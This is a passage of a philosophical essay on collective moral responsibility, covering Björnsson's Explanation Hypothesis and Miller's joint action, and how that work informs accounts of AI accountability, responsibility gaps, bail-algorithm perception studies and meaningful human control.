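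### The Explanation Hypothesis

Björnsson's solution begins with why we hold people responsible at all. He thinks that our practices of praise and blame developed largely because they change what people care about. If so, we should expect judgements of responsibility to pick out the attitudes from which good and bad outcomes flow. According to his Explanation Hypothesis, people consider someone responsible for an outcome to the extent that they believe three things about that person's motives:

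- Motives of this kind commonly explain outcomes of this kind.
- Motives of this kind tend to respond in the right way when people hold one another responsible.
- This person's motives are part of a significant explanation of this particular outcome.

A significant explanation is one that would satisfy us if we asked why something happened. When lightning burns down a house, we mention the lightning and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. If someone asks why the fish died in The Lake, a good answer is that Alice, Bill and Cecil didn't care enough about the environment. Naming only Alice would be misleading, because the others did just as much. Her motives belong to a significant explanation, but only together with theirs. In Adam's case, the obvious answer is that the mud released poison, and his carelessness adds nothing to that explanation.

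The hypothesis also accounts for omissions. In another of Björnsson's cases, Hannah has fallen into an old well and is clinging to a ledge. Three walkers, each believing that nobody else is near, hear her cries and ignore them. Any two of them could have pulled her out. They seem jointly responsible for the failure to save her, although none of them caused her fall or could have rescued her alone. But if one of them was wearing headphones and heard nothing, his lack of concern does not help explain why nobody saved her, so he is not one of those responsible.

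One possible objection to the hypothesis is that we say the fish died "because of" the three only because we already blame them. Björnsson (2021) has a good reply in *Being implicated*: explanations follow the same pattern when there is nobody to blame. Suppose that a barn door has three latches and needs any two of them closed to stay shut. All three are open, and the cattle push through. The door opened because the latches were open, but not because any one latch was.

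*Being implicated* also describes another case that tests the hypothesis. A normally reliable source has told a large group of people that their solvent is harmless, and they pour many times the amount needed to kill the fish into a lake. Adam adds some too, knowing that it is toxic. Björnsson judges that Adam is still not responsible for the dead fish. If he is right, Adam can be responsible only if the other polluters are at fault, and not merely because they are people rather than mud. The hypothesis predicts this, because a shared lack of concern explains the deaths only if the others are at fault too.

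The evidence for these verdicts is informal, mainly Björnsson's own judgements and what others told him. Even if he is right about how people judge, their judgements might be unfair, since Alice and Adam behaved identically. Björnsson compares them to two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom has a child run out in front of him. Luck affects what we are responsible for in such cases, and he thinks The Lake raises no new problem. But the comparison is imperfect, because the unlucky driver made the difference between life and death for a child, whereas Alice made no more difference than Adam did.

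Björnsson also accepts that explanations depend on what we expect of people. If a child breaks an arm in rough play, someone who thinks that mothers should be very protective is more likely to explain the injury by the mother's lack of concern. So to get from how people judge responsibility to who really is responsible, he needs to know which expectations are correct, and that is a question for ethics. Vincent's account of outcome-responsibility depends on norms in a similar way.

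### Joint action and climate change

Seumas Miller bases collective responsibility on joint action. People act jointly when each does their part to achieve a shared end, as when several friends carry a piano upstairs. They are then jointly responsible for the result. Björnsson argues that accounts of this kind cannot cover The Lake, because the three polluters had no common end and did not know about one another. Our blame also doesn't seem to rest on the assumption that they could reasonably have formed a plan together. This shows that joint responsibility does not require joint action, though joint action may still be the best explanation when people do work together.

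In the book's last chapter, Miller applies the theory to climate change, covering responsibility both for the harm already done and for limiting or adapting to it. He extends the theory to what he calls joint epistemic action, in which people cooperate to find something out, as a team of scientists does when it looks for the cause of climate change. Designing a policy to cut emissions is another example, because policymakers must discover how to achieve a goal they already have. They can fail even if everyone is willing to act. Governments must then carry out the policy, which requires further joint action at several levels of an organisation.

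The theory fits this future task better than past emissions, because scientists, ministers and officials can share the aim of limiting warming, whereas motorists have never shared the aim of causing it. Motorists are more like Alice, Bill and Cecil in that respect, and Björnsson mentions that drivers of large cars and frequent flyers may be jointly responsible for effects on the climate.

However, Alice thought that her solvent might do harm, while a motorist may be confident that one car makes no significant difference. Björnsson admits that such knowledge could undermine responsibility, because the motorist's choice would no longer show a lack of concern about the outcome. But it would not undermine responsibility if people have a moral reason to do their part in a cooperative scheme even when their own contribution achieves nothing. Motorists' responsibility for climate change then depends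 on whether such a reason exists and how strong it is. If it is very strong, many people will be responsible for many things, including the policies of every company they buy from.

Chapter 12, "Climate Change and Collective Responsibility", is the other chapter on the subject. The publisher's description of the collection presents climate harm as a test of whether compatibilist theory, designed for individual actions, also works for groups. The Lake suggests that the theory needs some changes, since none of the three polluters had guidance control over the outcome.

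### "Somebody else would have done it"

In *Being implicated*, Björnsson weakens the required link between a person's fault and the outcome. He had previously argued that guilt and indignation over a bad outcome are fitting only if the person's lack of proper concern explains it. He now requires only that this lack of concern be involved in a normal explanation of the outcome. The verdict on Alice stays the same, because her motives could already be one part of a joint explanation in chapter 11. The change matters more for people whose place others would have taken.

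Björnsson's main example is Doug, who sells Adele a dangerous drug. It triggers a psychosis, and she drives off a cliff and dies. In one version, Adele had a legitimate prescription and was on her way to a pharmacy for the same drug. In another, she was on her way to other dealers. She would have died in both versions even without Doug, so we can't say that she died because of his lack of concern. But Björnsson thinks that indignation at Doug over her death is fitting only in the version with the other dealers. There she died because she found somebody callous enough to sell her the drug, namely Doug, whereas the pharmacy could have supplied it without anyone being callous.

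Björnsson uses this to answer a common excuse. An engineer who designs a part for a land mine may say that many others would have taken the job. Björnsson replies that the mine still kills people because somebody was willing to design the part, and the engineer was the one who did. He thinks people can learn from such outcomes not to be willing to do such work, and that guilt and indignation exist partly to help people learn lessons of this kind.

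On this view, Doug's responsibility for the death depends on where Adele was going when he met her. This is odd, because he may not have known where she was going and his own conduct is the same in both versions. Björnsson also gives no general account of when a fault is involved in the right way. For example, he leaves open whether someone who joins a group engaged in genocide, but never has to contribute, is responsible for the killings.

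## What work on AI accountability took from the book

When an AI system harms someone, the people who built, bought and used it often did not intend or foresee the harm and could not have prevented it alone. Several writers on AI have turned to the 2011 collection for help with this problem. They mostly cite van de Poel's chapter, for its definitions. Other work resembles the book only because it starts from the same older sources, Hart or Fischer and Ravizza. One example is the theory of control over machines that van den Hoven helped to develop in 2018.

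### Why nobody may seem responsible

In 2004 Andreas Matthias drew attention to the "responsibility gap", in which an automated system causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) explain in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* that the conditions in doubt are control and foresight. An autonomous system acts without a person's direct control, and if it also learns from experience and its workings are opaque, its designers and users may be unable to foresee what it will do.

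The problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described in a 1980 article about public officials, is older than the responsibility gap. It arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard or impossible to say which of them is responsible. Most AI systems raise both problems, but each can occur without the other. The collapse of a bridge can raise the problem of many hands even if no computer was involved, and a programmer working alone could create a responsibility gap.

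How often a responsibility gap appears depends on what responsibility requires. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) starts from the principle of alternative possibilities, on which a person is responsible for an outcome only if she could have prevented it. When a group decides, there is often no such person. By this standard there is a responsibility gap for the dead fish in Björnsson's lake, since none of the three polluters could have saved them. Frankfurt rejected the principle, and compatibilists who follow him do not need it.

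Van de Poel went on to study many hands directly. In 2015 he, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart published *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. There he considers how people come to have forward-looking responsibilities, which others may assign because doing so would have good results, or which people may take on through a promise or their own initiative. This matters in a network of engineers, where each may have promised to deliver one component but nobody has promised to check that the components are safe together, so somebody has to assign that job. In later work with Sand, he asks similar questions about innovators, who must look after a product's future as well as answer for its past.

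### What the citing papers use

Van de Poel's chapter, *The relation between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility* (2011), has 102 citations in the Scopus database, according to Delft University of Technology's record. Two recent papers by computer scientists use it very differently.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents to be able to give accounts of their actions and demand them from others. They cite van de Poel for his list of nine meanings of "responsibility" and for the point that someone can cause a failure without being blameworthy. They draw their view of accountability mainly from research on public administration.

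They imagine robots bringing relief after an earthquake. One delivers supplies hours late because it met a hazard that was not on its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new map, and the robot replies that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old. The operator changes the limit to one hour and postpones the drones' maintenance so that they can map more often. Several drones later break down, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician. Van de Poel's separation of accountability from blame fits this case well. Questioning the robot is useful because it leads to a better rule, although nobody would think the robot deserved blame. The operator could be both accountable and at fault.

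In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), which also lists the chapter among its references, Baier, Klatt and colleagues use "backward responsibility" to mean a number. They take one run in which a program violated its specification and divide responsibility for the failure among the program's states, the situations it can be in. A state receives a share if some group of other states could have prevented the failure by behaving differently, but only with that state's help. The size of the share is the state's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what each member adds to a group over all the orders in which the group could form.

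In the lake example, the fish would have lived only if at least two polluters had held back, so the second person to hold back always makes the difference. Alice, Bill and Cecil each come second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of one third. This method is a good way to look for a bug, but it ignores motives and excuses. If the poison from the mud counted as two separate doses, Adam would get a third too.

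Lima and colleagues drew much of the questionnaire for their experiment from van de Poel. They mention Vincent's chapter only briefly, as an example of a structured account of responsibility.

### Human and AI bail decisions

The experiment used real cases from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Lima and colleagues drew 100 cases at random from the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, balancing them by the program's advice and by whether the defendant reoffended within two years. They treated risk scores of 1 to 5 as advice to grant bail and scores of 6 to 10 as advice to deny it.

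In Study 1, the AI program or a human advised a human judge, who always followed the advice. In Study 2, the program or a human judge made the decision. The researchers recruited 203 people in the United States for Study 1, of whom 200 passed the attention checks, and 197 for Study 2, of whom 194 passed. Each person read eight cases, four with a human and four with the AI, and rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements concerned the defendant's rights for some respondents and preventing new offences for others.

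The statements covered eight notions of responsibility, counting blame and praise as one. Six came from van de Poel's 2011 chapter and its 2015 successor. The other two, authority and power, came from Michael Davis's work on engineers' responsibility. The table shows how much higher people rated the human than the AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Notion | What respondents judged | Study 1: advisers | Study 2: decision-makers |
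|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Should ensure the right result | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Task | Has this as a task | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Authority | Has the authority to do it | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Power | Has the skills to do it | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | Led to the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Blame | Deserves blame for a bad outcome | 0.11 | 0.03 |
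| Praise | Deserves praise for a good outcome | 0.13 | 0.46* |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Respondents thought that humans had more authority, more skill and stronger duties than AI, but they blamed the two to a similar degree. This similarity is easy to overstate, because respondents blamed neither very much and rated blame in only some of the cases, which makes a small difference harder to detect. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all. Answerability received the highest, and respondents expected an AI that made the decision to justify it as much as they expected a human judge to.

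The result for blame conflicts with Vincent's account, in which capacities affect duties and duties affect blame. Respondents thought the AI was less capable than a human, but blamed it about as much. Lima and colleagues suggest that people start from causation when they assign blame, and that the AI and the human seemed to have caused the outcomes equally. They add that an AI may not be an appropriate target of blame, and that it has no assets to compensate anyone with. They are still open to holding AI systems responsible alongside the people who design and use them.

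The study measured opinion in 2021 among volunteers who were younger and more liberal than the American population. People might judge today's AI agents differently, because these agents plan and carry out long tasks, while COMPAS only produces risk scores. We also need conditions like van de Poel's to determine who is actually responsible, because opinion cannot settle that.

### An illustration: the developer, the court and the judge

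A hypothetical case shows how van de Poel's conditions would apply. Suppose a bail program counts a dismissed charge as a conviction and recommends against releasing a man who would have appeared for trial. The judge follows the recommendation, and the man spends two months in jail and loses his job.

The program does not meet the capacity condition, so it cannot be accountable in his sense. Its developers do meet it, their program contributed to the detention, and such a basic mistake is reason to suspect careless testing, so they are accountable and must explain themselves. If they skipped a standard check that would have found the error, they are also to blame. If they made every reasonable check and the county later changed the format of its records without telling them, their ignorance excuses them.

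The officials who adopted the program for the court have a forward-looking responsibility to see to it that bail decisions respect defendants' rights. They may delegate part of the work to a program, but then they have to supervise it. If they never looked at its results after buying it, they are accountable on van de Poel's 2011 view even if an annual review would have missed this error. They are to blame for the missing reviews, but whether they are also to blame for the two months in jail depends on whether reviews could have made a difference, as with the transport director and the bombed bus.

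The judge signed the order, so the man will probably blame her first. If the file in front of her showed that the charge had been dismissed and she had time to read it, she has no good excuse. But if she saw only a risk score and had three minutes for each case, she can plead ignorance. Her excuse then raises the question of whether the officials arranged her work so that she could not notice mistakes.

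If all the excuses succeed, nobody is to blame, although the developers, the officials and the judge have all had to answer for what they did. The man may still have a claim to compensation from the county.

### Van den Hoven and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked how people could keep enough control over machines to remain responsible for what the machines do. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Many governments and campaigners agreed that these weapons should stay under such control but had no detailed theory of what it was. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

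Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, the idea that responsible action comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they adapt the two parts of guidance control into two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. For example, an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals. Similarly, a weapon that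 fires at a building must be able to respond differently if children are inside.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose that programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

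"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018) introduces tracing with a drunk driver, a clear link to Dimock's chapter. Her principle for intoxicated offenders traces responsibility only to the offender's own earlier choice, whereas the 2018 version can trace it from one person to another. Drawing on work that van den Hoven published in 1998, the paper discusses a pilot who must check in advance whether an automatic collision-avoidance system will let him do his duty in an emergency. Responsibility for a crash may trace back to the pilot if he could have checked and did not, or to the designers if they made the check impossible.

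A court uses tracing after an assault to decide whether an offender who lacked control is still responsible because of his earlier drinking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead turn tracing into a requirement that designers and institutions should meet before anything goes wrong, partly by training the people who will use the machine. Meeting this requirement does not show that anybody was at fault, and it does not guarantee good conduct. A commander may have a weapon fully under control and deliberately use it for an unlawful attack.

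Dimock's objection that the courts asked about the wrong risk applies here too. A commander may know that a weapon sometimes misses but have no reason to expect it to mistake an ambulance for a tank. The tracing condition is fair only if it requires the commander to have understood the kind of failure that occurs.

The 2018 paper does not cite the 2011 collection, although van den Hoven co-edited it. Its reference list includes Fischer and Ravizza's book and a later volume by Vincent on neuroscience and the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless use the method that Vincent and van de Poel recommended. They take no position in the general debate on responsibility and put an existing compatibilist theory to practical use. According to their contribution statement, van den Hoven first conceived the approach and wrote the part on tracking and some of the part on tracing, while Santoni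 de Sio developed the concept and led the writing.

The account remains influential in philosophy, although *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested in law. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply it to AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approved every reply, she would gain little from the agent, but if she only occasionally checked the overall pattern, she would miss things she cares about. They propose that she set out in advance rules, values and conditions for referring messages to her, then inspect the results and revise the instructions. This is meant to make the agent track her broader commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, as well as her immediate wish to send a reply.

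### Another ship, and Hart again

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) come closest to the book's vocabulary in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They cite van de Poel's chapter as one of several works that draw on Hart, but do not cite Vincent's. Their own list, also based on Hart, consists of causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. They leave out capacity-responsibility because they assume the people concerned have the necessary capacities.

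Their main example is a fatal collision between a crewed vessel and a crewless ship. An operator on shore usually controls the crewless ship, but it can also sail by itself. Unlike Hart's captain, the operator is one of many candidates for responsibility, along with the technology company, the manufacturer and the owner. Porter and colleagues draw diagrams that link each candidate to particular decisions and outcomes, and they give conditions for each link. For example, a person is morally accountable for a harm only if she helped to cause it, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or standard of care.

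Porter and colleagues use "accountable" for someone who deserves resentment or blame, whom van de Poel would call blameworthy. They also require that the person caused the outcome, so the director who neglected inspections would not be accountable for the bombing. They count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both Alice's solvent and Adam's therefore count as causes of the fish's deaths, since each dose belonged to a combination that was enough to kill them. Adam was careless and could foresee the danger, so he seems to meet all their conditions for accountability. Anyone who shares Björnsson's judgement that Adam is not responsible for the deaths will need a further condition.

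The diagrams are most useful for spotting unfair blame. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues call people in the driver's position "liability sinks" or, borrowing a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a wider failure.

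### Does naming a gap help to fill it?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four responsibility gaps:

- Culpability: nobody is properly to blame for a harm.
- Moral accountability: people cannot explain to one another what they did with a system and why.
- Public accountability: officials cannot explain to citizens decisions that they made with a system's help.
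- Active responsibility: the people who develop and use a system are not sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to fulfil it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites their article in warning that companies may soon deploy large numbers of AI agents with no responsible person or organisation behind them.

One could object that dividing a responsibility gap into four does not fill any of them. If nobody meets the conditions for blame, finer distinctions will not change that. Nor will they overcome the practical obstacles. The Uber driver, for example, needed a prosecutor willing to look at the company more than she needed these distinctions. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, describes unclear legal requirements, systems that change faster than the arrangements for checking them, and accountability being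 shifted away from those who really bear it.

The best reply is that the gaps need different remedies, so we have to tell them apart before we can close them. In the bail case, officials can close a gap in active responsibility by giving somebody the job of reviewing the program's results. They can close a gap in accountability by making the program display the reasons for its results, and legislators can arrange compensation without proof of fault. These measures don't create blame where everyone has a good excuse, and they shouldn't, because a gap in blame is sometimes correct.

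Baum and colleagues go further by proposing a new norm, "strict moral answerability". The research leader would have to answer for what her email agent did even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Van de Poel's accountability, by contrast, requires some reason to suspect wrongdoing. The new norm would fill part of the gap, but it needs a defence, like the reactive norms that Vincent discusses. A leader who took every sensible precaution may fairly ask why she must still answer for what the agent did just because she had the opportunity to take them. If the norm is justified, it gives the people whom the agent harmed a right to an explanation from her, but not to see her punished.
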